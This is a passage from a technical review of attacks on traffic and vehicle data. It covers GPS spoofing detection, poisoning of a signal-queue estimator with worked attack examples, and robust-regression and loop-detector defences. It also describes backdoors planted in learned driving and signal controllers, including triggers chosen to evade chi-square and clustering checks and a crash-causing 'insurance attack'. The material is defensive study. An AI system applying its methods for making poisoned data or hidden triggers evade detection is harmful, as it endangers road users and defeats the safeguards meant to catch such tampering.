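In 2019, Wang, Masoud and Khojandi made a cleaner comparison of decision rules by applying a chi-square test and a one-class support vector machine to residuals from the same Kalman filter. That filter used the Intelligent Driver Model and data from the vehicle ahead. They also ran the chi-square test with a simpler filter that ignored the vehicle ahead.

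The test used 200 seconds of driving and all four shapes of error. The researchers varied the size of the errors and the simulated follower's reaction delay, and calculated the ROC AUC for each of the nine combinations.

With no delay and the largest errors, the chi-square test had an AUC of 0.906 without data on the vehicle ahead and 0.972 with it. Replacing the test with the support vector machine, still using that data, raised the AUC to 0.981. With the smallest errors, the three AUCs were 0.729, 0.923 and 0.936.

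Across all nine combinations, adding information about the vehicle ahead raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.19, and switching to the support vector machine raised it by 0.002 to 0.014. In every combination, the gain from the added information was at least seven times the gain from the switch. The simulated follower used the same driver model as the filter, which probably inflates the gain from the added information.

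The learned detector did better in all nine comparisons, but part of its small gain may come from using recent residuals rather than from learning. It switches between several learned boundaries according to the average of those residuals, whereas the chi-square test uses one reading at a time.

Wang, Masoud and Khojandi introduced the support vector machine because a delayed reaction biases the residuals, which breaks an assumption of the chi-square test. Its advantage over that test did not consistently grow with the delay, as it should have if this bias were the main cause. The advantage grew for medium-sized errors and stayed about the same for large ones, but for small errors it was smallest at the longest delay. The support vector machine was also slightly ahead with no delay. The differences are small and the test drive was short, so chance could account for some of this pattern.

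The study did not test the support vector machine without data on the vehicle ahead, so it cannot show whether a learned rule could make up for that missing information.

### A spoofed rover in Tucson

A more recent comparison uses public recordings of real GPS spoofing. In *GPS-IDS*, Abrar, Youssef and colleagues (2024) built a one-tenth-scale self-driving rover and sent it false GPS signals by radio in Tucson, Arizona. They kept the signal's range under 3 metres to avoid disturbing other receivers. The rover's autopilot had a built-in safety check that reacts when the Kalman filter's variances for any two sensors stay above a threshold for one second.

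Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, trained a neural network on physics-based inputs from some of these recordings. For each GPS reading, they take the rover's movement according to GPS, subtract the movement its other sensors imply, and scale the difference by its normal uncertainty. The network receives this residual, its rate of change, the amount by which it exceeds the normal level, a running total of that excess, and a flag for missing data.

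Sabir and colleagues compared the network with the rover's Kalman filter detector on one continuous drive that included two attacks. Neither detector had trusted data from outside the vehicle. Both caught both attacks:

- The network took 16 seconds to detect one attack and 54 seconds to detect the other. It also flagged 29 clean records, in two separate episodes.
- The Kalman filter detector took 22 and 29 seconds and raised no false alarms.

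On this drive, the model-based detector did better overall. It took 25.5 seconds on average to detect an attack, compared with 35 for the network, and all its alarms were correct. Both averages are longer than the 20 seconds that an average attack lasted in the Seattle experiment. Sabir and colleagues describe the two detectors as complementary because the network also gives a probability and shows the evidence behind it. They acknowledge that a single drive is a case study, and two attacks cannot establish which detector is better in general.

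The network flagged only 0.3% of clean records on the largest set of recordings, where it reached an F1 of 0.91, but it flagged 12.7% on the continuous drive. One possible reason is that Abrar and colleagues recorded normal and attacked driving for the larger set in separate sessions and merged the data afterwards, so a learned detector could pick up differences between sessions that have nothing to do with spoofing. Sabir and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out coordinates and times, and by keeping records from the same stretch of driving together when they split the data. The continuous drive avoids the problem because it captures the change from normal to spoofed signals in one session.

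Sabir and colleagues also gave the same physics-based inputs to four other learning methods. On test data from the largest set, all five methods had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.93. Their network had the fewest false alarms, but a method based on decision trees had the highest F1.

Changing the inputs made a much larger difference. When the researchers removed the running total, the network's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.21. The network missed half the attacks, and its average delay in detecting the others rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds. The effect was weaker at a second site, where the F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

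The running total helped here even though CUSUM's total did badly against the drift in Wang's experiment. CUSUM added up residuals from a filter that had already accepted false positions, so a slow drift produced only small residuals. Sabir and colleagues take the expected movement from sensors other than GPS, so accepting a false position does not corrupt the next expected movement. They can also let the total fade over time, which lets them subtract less from each score without the total growing indefinitely on clean data.

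## Can poisoned records be removed before a traffic estimator is fitted?

The detectors compared so far check a vehicle's readings as it drives. Many traffic estimators instead fit a model to a batch of records from many vehicles, so a defender can try to remove the false records first. Removing them is hard if the attacker knows the estimator and makes only small changes.

Wang's main example is an estimator of the queue at a traffic light. The estimator fits a new line to the latest data in every signal cycle. Falsifying those data is training-time poisoning because it makes the fitted line wrong. The harm normally ends with the cycle, but the defender has very little time to inspect the records.

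### Estimating a queue from travel times

The estimator uses two virtual trip lines, which are imaginary lines across the road before and after the junction. A sample of vehicles or phones report when they cross each line and otherwise stay silent, which protects privacy. The method, as Wang describes it, has four steps:

1. Calculate each vehicle's delay from its travel time between the two lines.
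2. Split the records into signal cycles. A sudden jump in delay marks the start of a new cycle.
3. Fit a straight line to the delays in each cycle by least squares, which means making the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible.
4. Calculate the queue from the point where the line reaches zero delay.

The line slopes downwards because the first vehicle to arrive after the light turns red waits longest. If the line is

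delay = b + w·(arrival time)

then it reaches zero at −b/w. Vehicles that arrive later than this are not held up, so the estimated queue length is proportional to −b/w.

In an invented example, five vehicles arrive ten seconds apart with true delays of 40, 32, 24, 16 and 8 seconds. These delays lie exactly on a line with a slope of −0.8 that reaches zero 50 seconds after the first arrival. An attacker then lowers the first vehicle's delay and raises the last vehicle's, each by 4 seconds.

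| Vehicle | Arrival (s) | True delay (s) | Reported delay (s) | Fitted line (s) | Residual (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poisoned) | 0 | 40 | 36 | 36.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 32 | 32 | 30.4 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 17.6 | −1.6 |
| 5 (poisoned) | 40 | 8 | 12 | 11.2 | +0.8 |

The slope flattens to −0.64 and the line reaches zero at 57.5 seconds, so the estimated queue is 15% too long. The same changes to vehicles 2 and 4 would have moved the crossing only to 53.3 seconds. Vehicles near the ends of the queue affect the slope more, and Wang analyzed the estimator and confirmed that attacks on them do the most damage.

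### The attack as a two-level problem

Wang describes the attack as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the changes to the data that move the estimated queue furthest from its true value. In the inner problem, the estimator fits its line to whatever data it receives. The attacker has to solve both together, because each change to the data leads to a new line:

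- Outer problem: choose data x to maximise (b̂/ŵ − b/w)², where b and w come from the clean data.
- Inner problem: b̂ and ŵ are the intercept and slope of the least-squares line for x.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues use the same two-level form as a general framework for attacks on transport data. The framework usually assumes that the attacker knows both the data and the model, so it describes a worst case.

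The outer problem also has limits that keep the attack stealthy. No value may change by more than a set amount, and vehicles must cross both trip lines in a plausible order, with a minimum time between vehicles. In the example, the vehicles leave the junction after 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48 seconds in the true data, and after 36, 42, 44, 46 and 52 seconds in the false data. The false data keep the same order, with gaps of at least two seconds, so they would pass a simple check on the order.

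The inner problem also limits the slope of the fitted line, which depends on how quickly the queue clears once the light turns green. Traffic engineers know roughly how quickly that happens, so the estimator can reject slopes outside a normal range. If the slope in the example could be no flatter than −0.7, the fitted line would reach zero at 54.3 seconds instead of 57.5.

In Wang's test, the slope reached its limit after about a dozen small changes to the data. After that, the attacker could only shift the line sideways, and the error grew more slowly. Older attack methods that ignored the limit sometimes reduced the error they had already caused. Limiting the slope is therefore a useful defence, although it does not stop the attack.

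*Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a junction whose signal controller used the poisoned estimates. Total delay rose by 8% on average in medium traffic and by 15% in heavy traffic. It did not change in light traffic, when no queue formed.

### Three defences that use only the suspect data

Huber regression, RANSAC and TRIM all try to fit a good line despite some bad records. None of them needs data from another source.

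**Huber regression** reduces the influence of records far from the line. Least squares gives a residual r a penalty of r²/2. Huber regression uses the same penalty for residuals up to a threshold k, but beyond it the penalty is k·|r| − k²/2, which grows more slowly. With a threshold of 2 seconds, a residual of 10 seconds has a penalty of 18 instead of 50. In the queue example every residual is below 2 seconds, so Huber regression gives the same wrong line as least squares.

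**RANSAC** (random sample consensus) fits lines to small random groups of records and keeps a line if enough of the full set of records lie within a set tolerance of it. Suppose the tolerance is 2.5 seconds, to allow for ordinary noise. In the example, only the three honest records lie within 2.5 seconds of the true line, but all five records lie within 2 seconds of a line through the two poisoned ones, so RANSAC would choose the second line.

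**TRIM** was designed for deliberate poisoning. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), who introduced it in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, assume that the defender knows how many records are honest. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick that many records at random and fit a line to them.
2. Calculate the residuals of all records from this line.
3. Keep the records with the smallest residuals, again as many as are assumed to be honest, and fit a new line to them.
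4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

The original tests of TRIM used models that predict drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices. The attacker added between 4% and 20% poisoned records to the training data. TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. In one comparison, RANSAC left an error 4.7 times that of the clean model, and Huber regression did worse than no defence.

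Jagielski and colleagues explain that Huber regression and RANSAC are designed to handle outliers, while their attack produced records similar to the honest ones. Huber regression can work well when the poisoned records stand out. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, added 2% poisoned records to the drug-dose data, with doses at the opposite end of the permitted range. The median error of the seven models they tested rose from 8.5 to 11.1, but that of Huber regression rose only from 8.40 to 8.46.

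Müller and colleagues also criticise TRIM's assumption that the defender knows how many records are poisoned. They poisoned 4% of the data and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Guessing too low or too high increased the error, because low guesses left poisoned records in the data and high guesses removed useful clean ones. Their improved version, iTrim, searches for the best percentage to use. They tested it on 26 datasets and concluded that it works against the attacks they considered, but none of their examples involves traffic.

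### Why honest records can have the largest residuals

In the queue example, cleaning the data by fitting a line, removing the records furthest from it and fitting again makes the estimate worse. The two poisoned records pull the first line towards themselves, so their residuals are only 0.8 seconds. Honest vehicles 2 and 4 have the largest residuals, at 1.6 seconds, so their records are removed instead. The new line reaches zero at 60 seconds, which is further from the true value than the first line's estimate.

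TRIM tries to avoid this problem by starting from a random group instead of all the data, but it can still end up with the wrong records. There are ten ways to pick three of the five vehicles as a starting group. Working through all ten gives these results:

| Starting groups | Records kept at the end | Line reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2, 3 and 4 (all honest) | 50.0 s |
| 2 of 10 | 1, 3 and 4 | 55.2 s |
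| 2 of 10 | 2, 3 and 5 | 57.8 s |
| 5 of 10 | 1, 3 and 5 | 60.0 s |

Running TRIM several times and keeping the best fit would not reliably remove the poisoned records. Vehicles 2, 3 and 4 lie exactly on one line, and vehicles 1, 3 and 5 lie exactly on another. Both groups have zero error, so there is no way to tell from the data which one is free of poisoned records.

This agrees with what Jagielski and colleagues proved about TRIM. Let α be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of honest ones. If TRIM finds the best possible solution, its line fits at least a fraction 1 − α of the honest records, with a mean squared error at most 1/(1 − α) times that of the clean model. With α at 20%, the line fits at least 80% of the honest records, and the error is at most 1.25 times as large. In the queue example α is 2/3, so the guarantee covers only one of the three honest records. TRIM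 may also stop at a worse solution, as it did for four of the ten starting groups.

Two poisoned records out of five is a large share, and TRIM would do better with more unpoisoned records. But an estimator that starts over each signal cycle may have only a few sampled vehicles, whereas the experiments on drug doses and house prices had hundreds of records.

### A queue calculated from wired detectors

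Wang proposes comparing the suspect queue with one calculated from wired loop detectors and signal phase times, which Wang treats as trusted data because they do not travel by radio.

A loop detector records when each vehicle drives onto it and off it. As a queue builds up over the loop, vehicles spend longer on it, and the gaps between them change. Wang uses an existing method that detects sudden changes in these times and links them to shockwaves, the boundaries between stopped and moving traffic that the LWR equation describes. The method can measure a queue that extends beyond the loop.

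Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loop lies 100 metres before the stop line. When the light turns green, the vehicles start one after another, and this starting wave travels backwards at 20 km/h, reaching the loop after 18 seconds. Vehicles from further back then cross the loop close together at 50 km/h, until the last queued vehicle has passed and the gaps become longer.

If this happens 12.6 seconds after the wave reached the loop, the queue was 150 metres long. The wave takes 9 seconds to cover the extra 50 metres, and the last vehicle takes 3.6 seconds to drive back over them.

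The detector subtracts the phone-based queue estimate from the loop-based one. An isolation forest takes this difference as input for the current signal cycle and the two before it. Wang includes the earlier cycles because random errors are unlikely to produce three large differences in a row. After an alarm, the loop-based estimate replaces the phone-based one.

The loop-based queue can also help identify the poisoned vehicles. The algorithm draws many random groups of vehicles, fits a line to each group, and keeps the line whose queue is closest to the loop-based one. It then marks every vehicle far from this line as suspicious.

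In the five-vehicle example, suppose the loop data imply that the delay reached zero at 51 seconds. The line through vehicles 2, 3 and 4 gives 50 seconds and the line through 1, 3 and 5 gives 60, so the algorithm can now choose the honest group, 2, 3 and 4. But if an error in the loop data moved the reference to 53 seconds, the closest group of three would be vehicles 1, 2 and 4, which gives 54.2 seconds and includes a poisoned vehicle. An error of 6% in the reference is enough to make the algorithm pick the wrong line, because many different lines give similar queues.

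### Results at a simulated junction and on recorded traffic

Wang tested the method at a simulated junction with fixed signal times, attacking a few randomly chosen cycles. The detector found 60% of the attacked cycles, and 58% of its alarms were correct, which gives an F1 of 0.59. Correcting the queue after each alarm reduced the average error from 18% to 14%.

The algorithm identified only 21% of the poisoned vehicles, and only 32% of the vehicles it marked were poisoned. For every 100 poisoned vehicles, it would miss 79 and mark about 45 honest ones. Deleting the marked vehicles' data would remove more honest records than false ones. Wang recommends treating a mark only as a reason to examine the vehicle's data more closely at other junctions.

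When the travel times had more measurement noise, the detection F1 score fell to 0.33 and 72% of the alarms were false. At that noise level, an unpoisoned estimate can differ from the loop-based queue by as much as a poisoned one.

Wang, Wang and Ban (2024) report much better results for the same approach in a later conference paper, *Infrastructure-enabled Defense Methods against Data Poisoning Attacks on Traffic State Estimation*. They used a simulated junction and recorded vehicle tracks from the public NGSIM collection, but the attacks on the recorded traffic were artificial.

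| Test | Detection: precision / recall / F1 | Queue error before and after correction | Poisoned vehicles: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissertation, simulation | 0.58 / 0.60 / 0.59 | 18% → 14% | 0.32 / 0.21 |
| Dissertation, more noise | 0.28 / 0.41 / 0.33 | 28% → 25% | 0.19 / 0.18 |
| 2024 paper, simulation | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 26% → 4% | 0.97 / 0.92 |
| 2024 paper, recorded traffic | 0.91 / 0.95 / 0.93 | 54% → 8% | 0.89 / 0.74 |

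The 2024 paper does not explain why its results are better than the earlier ones. Its attacks caused larger errors, which are easier to notice, and a more accurate loop-based queue estimate would also help. The paper reports an F1 of 0.87 for identifying poisoned vehicles in recorded traffic, but the precision and recall in its table give 0.81. Until the difference between the two sets of results is explained, the later figures show what the method may achieve under good conditions, and the earlier ones show how badly it can perform.

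The dissertation's measure of queue error is also unclear. According to the text, it compares each estimate with the true queue from the simulator, but the printed formula compares it with the loop-based queue. By that formula, every corrected cycle would automatically have zero error.

If the loop-based queue estimate is trustworthy and accurate, an operator could use it in every cycle and ignore the phone data. In the dissertation's simulation, the estimate was very close to the true queue, so this might have worked better than relying on a detector that missed 40% of the attacks. Wang and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that loop-based estimates often contain errors too, and they suggest combining the two estimates according to how reliable each one is.

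Identifying poisoned vehicles is useful mainly for junctions without loops, because a vehicle caught at one junction is suspect at the next. In the 2024 paper, checking vehicles at two junctions instead of one raised recall by about 30%. This requires recognising the same vehicle at both, which reduces the privacy that the virtual trip lines were meant to protect.

### How the defences compare as the attack grows

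Wang compared the loop-based method with Huber regression, RANSAC and TRIM over more than a hundred signal cycles. The attack took between 10 and 110 steps, each changing the data a little further. The errors are measured against the queue estimated from clean data, so they cannot be compared directly with those in the table above.

| Defence | Weak attack (10 to 30 steps) | Strong attack (more than 50 steps) |
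|---|---|---|
| RANSAC | Almost no benefit | Almost no benefit |
| Huber regression | No benefit | Clearly lower error, but still rising |
| TRIM | No benefit | Clearly lower error, but still rising |
| Loop-based method | Error of 4.5% at 10 steps | Error of 7% at 110 steps |

Huber regression and TRIM helped only once the changes were large enough to stand out. A careful attacker could therefore keep the changes below that size and accept a smaller effect. The loop-based method did better at every attack strength, but its error still rose because the detector missed some attacked cycles and left their false queues uncorrected.

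As with the roadside units in Wang's GPS experiment, much of this advantage probably comes from the extra data, which the other three methods lack.

Another option is to keep all the records and make the estimator less sensitive to any one of them. *Robust Estimation of Traffic Arrival Rates at Signalized Intersections* (2025) describes a method that estimates several quantities jointly from sparse connected-vehicle data. Spoofing, a form of live falsification, increased the error by at most 1.2 vehicles, which is small for a queue of 30 vehicles but large for a queue of five.

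### Steering a model towards a chosen target

In a model-targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong model and changes the training data step by step until the fitted model matches it, rather than trying to cause the largest possible error. Wang and colleagues study this form of training-time poisoning in a 2025 paper.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining distance G to the target shrinks by at least a fixed share at every step:

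G after k steps ≤ (1 − σ/L)ᵏ · G at the start

σ and L measure the curvature of the distance as a function of the data. If σ/L is 0.1, for example, at most 12% of the distance remains after 20 steps.

The proof requires the attacker to know the training data and the model completely. The model must have a single solution, which changes at most in proportion to changes in the data. The target must be attainable, meaning that some permitted set of changes would produce it. The distance to the target must also be strongly convex in the data, which implies that only one set of data comes closest to the target. This last condition is demanding, because a model with two or three parameters and hundreds of training records can usually be brought to the same target in many ways.

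The paper tests the attack on one model, a support vector machine that predicts lane changes from a vehicle's sideways speed and the space ahead of it. The training data came from vehicle tracks recorded on the US-101 motorway in California. In the clean model, the two features had weights of −7.64 and −13.34. The attacker wanted to make the weights equal, and slight changes to four records were enough to do so. The paper reports no test on a queue estimator and no attempt to filter out the four records.

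An earlier experiment gives a better idea of what a filter could do. In their 2024 journal article, Wang and colleagues attacked a support vector machine that distinguishes lorries from cars by how they accelerate and brake, again aiming for equal weights. They trained an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine on clean data and used both to look for the poisoned records:

- When the attacker slightly changed six existing records, neither detector found them.
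- When the attacker added new records with an older method, four were enough to reach the target. They lay at the edge of the permitted range, and the detectors found all of them.
- When the attacker added records that resembled honest ones, the attack needed nine, and the detectors found none.

Filtering therefore made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The detectors were also trained on clean data, which a defender may not have.

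The convergence proof covers only how quickly the attack approaches an attainable target, so it does not show that every such attack can escape a filter. It does suggest that defenders should try to make harmful targets unattainable. Rejecting large changes helps, as do limits on the fitted model, such as the range of slopes in the queue estimator. If a model is refitted regularly, defenders could also compare its new parameters with the old ones. Four slightly altered lane-change records may each look normal, but it would be easy to see that weights that had been very different were suddenly equal.

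Wang and colleagues also recommend measuring how far a model's solution can move for a given change in the data before putting the model into service. The Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on the ratio of the first change to the second. In the queue estimator it becomes very large when the fitted line is nearly flat, because a small change in slope then greatly shifts the time at which the line reaches zero delay. With an average delay of 24 seconds at an average arrival time of 20 seconds, changing the slope from −0.8 to −0.7 shifts that time by about 4 seconds, while changing it from −0.2 to −0.1 shifts it by 120 seconds.

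## Can hidden triggers be found when they look like ordinary driving?

Comparing a refitted model with its predecessor can reveal poisoning that changes the model's general behaviour, but a backdoor is designed to leave that behaviour alone. This form of training-time poisoning trains a model to misbehave only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its inputs. On all other inputs, the model acts almost exactly like a clean one.

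Average performance therefore does not reveal the trigger. As an invented example, suppose a cruise controller crashes whenever it meets the trigger, which occurs by chance once in 10 million kilometres. A test drive of 100,000 kilometres would have a 99% chance of missing the trigger, but the attacker, who knows what it is, can produce it at will.

All the attacks in this section poison training data. In most of the traffic studies, the attacker then triggers the backdoor by driving a real car in a certain way. The sensor readings are accurate at that moment, so there is no falsified live data to detect.

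### One learned driver on a ring road

On a crowded ring road, small differences in speed between human drivers grow into stop-and-go waves. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in a controller that learns to remove these waves. They are a different group from the one that ran the GPS and queue experiments.

They simulated 21 vehicles on a 230-metre track, with the Intelligent Driver Model standing in for human drivers. A neural network controlled one driverless car. The network had learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions in the simulator and adjusting itself to earn a higher reward. The reward rose when all vehicles drove close to the desired speed and changed speed little. The network used the positions and speeds of its own car and the car ahead to choose an acceleration. The clean network smoothed out the traffic in about 50 seconds.

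The researchers then retrained the network on 80,000 genuine records and 800 poisoned ones (about 1%). Each record paired a traffic situation with an acceleration. The poisoned records paired a particular combination of speeds and gap with a harmful acceleration.

The triggers were chosen to be physically plausible, with speeds that vehicles can reach and gaps that leave room for the car ahead. They were also kept close to genuine data, as measured by a distance closely related to the chi-square score of a Kalman filter. By this measure, 99% of genuine records lay within 27 of the average. Typical triggers lay at 15.5 for one attack and 8.8 for the other, so a test with a threshold of 27 would not flag them.

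Without the trigger, the backdoored network earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one. The largest loss in any test was 1%. With the trigger, the results were very different:

- In the congestion attack, the car ahead slowed slightly and the backdoored car braked at 2.1 metres per second squared. The clean network would have accelerated gently. Stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds later, and some vehicles came to a standstill.
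- In the "insurance attack", named after the false claim it would support, the backdoored car accelerated into the car ahead and hit it within a second. The attack worked in all 20 runs from different starting conditions. The clean network braked and avoided the crash.

On a two-lane ring, the crash blocked one lane and set off waves in the other.

These are simulations in which the attacker has the genuine data, retrains the network and hands it to the user. An attacker who could only add records to a shared dataset might find it harder to plant the same backdoor.

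### Spectral signatures

Wang and colleagues tried to find the poisoned records with two learned tests from image and text recognition. Both tests rely on the network processing poisoned records differently from clean ones, even if the records look normal. Both also need the training data, so a buyer who receives only the finished controller cannot run them.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for one direction in which poisoned records stand out:

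1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all records with the same label and note the values that each produces in a late layer of the network. These values are the record's features.
3. Subtract the average and find the direction in which the features vary most.
4. Score each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned. Then train again.

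Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 clean records average 0 along this direction with a standard deviation of 1, and five poisoned records lie at 12. The overall average is 0.6. Each poisoned record scores 130, while a clean record at 2 scores about 2. But if the poisoned records lie at 1, they score only 0.9 and the clean record at 2 scores 3.8, so the method would remove clean records first.

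Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates clean and poisoned records almost completely if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share. This guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of records are poisoned, and about 24.5σ apart when 1% are. The method can work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a small share of poisoned records is hard to find.

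In tests on photographs, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor in a class of 5,000. The method removed most of these images, and often all of them. After retraining, the network misclassified images containing the trigger at a rate within 1% of a clean network's. The same calculation failed on the raw images because poisoned and clean images separated only in the network's features.

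### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from a similar idea. If an attacker has trained a network to label stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, the network can reach that label by recognising either a real speed-limit sign or a stop sign and a sticker. The activations, which are the values in the network's last hidden layer, should differ between the two cases.

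The method compresses these activations to about ten numbers per record and splits the records under each label into two clusters. It does this even when the data is clean, so the defender has to check whether the split indicates poisoning. A cluster with much less than half of a label's records is suspicious, as is a high silhouette score, which is close to 0 when the clusters overlap and close to 1 when they are compact and far apart. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and see whether it gave those records a different label.

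Chen and colleagues found almost all poisoned records among handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews when between 10% and 33% of the affected class was poisoned. Silhouette scores were at most 0.11 for clean classes and 0.13 or more for most poisoned classes. They assume that the attacker has poisoned less than half of a class.

### Why the tests missed the driving triggers

A cruise controller outputs an acceleration instead of a label, so Wang and colleagues sorted the records into accelerating and braking sets. Neither test separated the poisoned records from the genuine ones. The poisoned records had spectral scores within the genuine range, and clustering mixed the two groups together. In one example, the silhouette score was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data. The threshold Chen and colleagues had suggested, between 0.10 and 0.15, would have raised a false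 alarm on the clean driving data.

There are several possible reasons. The poisoned share was small, and the attackers had picked triggers that resembled genuine records. "Accelerating" also covers a much wider range of driving situations than "speed-limit sign", so its clean data may already form well-separated groups. The study did not test these explanations separately.

Experiments with images suggest that poisoned data is much harder to find when it resembles clean data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had features close to those of the class they were hidden in. They made up 100 of 800 images, a much larger share than on the ring road. Spectral signatures still found none of them for most pairs of classes, even though the defender knew which class to search.

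Activation clustering has a similar weakness. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), it fails when the trigger is a single pixel in a small photograph. But Tran and colleagues detected single-pixel triggers in the same collection of photographs, so running both tests could help with images. Newer defences still build on these methods. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses spectral signatures to pick out suspicious records before further cleaning.

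### What a physics check can still catch

The situations and accelerations in the poisoned driving records are both possible. As Wang and colleagues explain, only the pairing is harmful. A motion model or traffic flow model that checks whether a situation could occur will therefore accept the trigger. When the attacker later creates the trigger by driving, the situation really occurs, so residuals stay normal and no vehicle appears or vanishes. An attacker must design a false jam carefully to satisfy a flow model, but a real car satisfies it automatically. A check strict enough to reject the trigger would also reject honest records of the same situation.

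A model can still test whether the action fits the situation. In an invented example, a car drives at 10 metres per second, 15 metres behind a car travelling at 6. With the parameter values used earlier, the Intelligent Driver Model gives a deceleration of about 2.6 metres per second squared. If a training record shows the car accelerating at 0.7, it would hit the car ahead in about three seconds. Every value in the record is possible, but the acceleration is 3.3 metres per second squared higher than the model's.

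This check might well catch the insurance attack, where the clean network braked at 3.0 and the backdoored one accelerated at 0.8. It could also run in the finished car, without access to the training data, and block unsafe accelerations.

The congestion attack would be harder to catch. Braking with plenty of room ahead is safe for the car itself, and drivers do it for reasons the record leaves out, such as a pedestrian near the kerb. A controller that smooths traffic is also supposed to drive differently from an average driver, so its actions will often differ from the model's. Wang and colleagues did not test this kind of check, and its false alarm rate is unknown.

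Some backdoor attacks also falsify the rewards in the training data. A defender who knows the reward formula, as on the ring road, can recalculate each reward from the recorded speeds and compare it with the recorded reward. This check would not help against the ring-road attack, because its poisoned records contain no rewards, only situations and accelerations.

Checking whether rewards look normal is a weaker test than recalculating them. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that keeps falsified rewards consistent with the rewards the controller expects later. The attack succeeded almost every time in 12 Atari video games without harming normal play. Recalculation could still expose the changed rewards if the recorded situations are accurate.

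### A traffic light that serves one car

Zhang, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems*, planted a backdoor in a signal controller. The controller normally tries to reduce the waiting time of all vehicles at the junction, but when a car drives in a special way that serves as the trigger, it considers only that car's waiting time. They report that the backdoor has a negligible effect on normal operation.

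Counting vehicles would not reveal the attack, because every car and every queue is real. Loop detectors could show that the signal is keeping a long queue waiting, which is again a test of whether the action fits the situation. But ordinary signals sometimes give a green phase to a short queue, and the attacker may need only one such phase.

Triggers can also be spread across several vehicles and moments. *Don't Watch Me* (2022) used such triggers against learned driving controllers. The attacks succeeded more than 98.5% of the time, while normal performance changed by less than 3.1%. A test that examines each moment separately could easily miss such a trigger.

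### Testing the controller instead of its data

Several methods from 2026 look for backdoors in a controller's actions, so they work without the training data. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, calculate a drift score at every step:

score = ½ · Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability that the controller assigns to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of pₖ in clean runs. The formula resembles the chi-square test but uses clean runs in place of the motion model. Yu and colleagues found that a backdoor shifts these probabilities slightly even when the trigger is absent. On four Atari games, the ROC AUC was above 0.90.

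After five suspicious steps in a row, the method replaces about half of the controller's actions with the action taken most often at that point in clean runs. In the game Breakout, this raised the average score under attack from 33 to 518. This replacement would probably work less well on a road, where the traffic at a given second differs from one trip to the next. Yu and colleagues have not tested attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

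*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) checks the action and the situation together. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to clean runs. The uncertainty rises when a combination of situation and action is unlike those in the clean runs. Across seven games, the average ROC AUC was about 0.86, both for triggers inserted into the controller's view and for triggers made up of an opponent's moves. An opponent's moves more closely resemble a malicious car ahead. But the triggers on the ring road were chosen to resemble genuine situations, and Guo and Huang did not test a driving controller. Both methods also depend on clean runs.

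Another option is to search for the trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) simulates sequences of an opponent's actions to find ones that make the controller perform badly, then steers the controller away from them. But a search can miss a rare trigger. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues used an existing tool to search for dangerous situations in a backdoored cruise controller, and it found one crash in 30 trials.

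The controllers were much simpler than a neural network, with only a few parameters fitted to driving records. Small changes to part of these records made the controller overreact when traffic ahead sped up and slowed down in a particular rhythm. Cars with clean controllers never crashed, but the backdoored car crashed in every simulation where the attacker drove in this rhythm with peak accelerations of at least 3.5 metres per second squared.

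A vehicle model can help where a check on individual records cannot. An engineer can use the equations for the car and its controller to calculate how strongly the car amplifies each rhythm, including rhythms that no test drive contained. Burbano and colleagues use this calculation to limit the strongest amplification when they fit the controller. With this limit, their data-poisoning attack caused no crashes in several simulations. The calculation relies on a linear approximation of the car and its controller, so it would not apply directly to a neural network like the one on the ring road.

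## What happens when the detector itself learns from poisoned data?

Many detectors need clean data to learn from or compare with. An attacker who poisons those data can make the detector give wrong results. Attackers often use this training-time poisoning to prepare for live falsification. They first get the detector to treat a certain false reading as normal, then send that reading while the system is running.

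### A threshold that moves

In a hypothetical example, a detector compares a car's GPS speed with its wheel speed. Developers collect 100 differences from clean data, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. They set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations above the mean. An attacker who plans to raise the GPS speed by 5 metres per second adds records with that difference to the training data.

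| Records added | Average (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) | Alarm threshold (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.11 | 3.38 |
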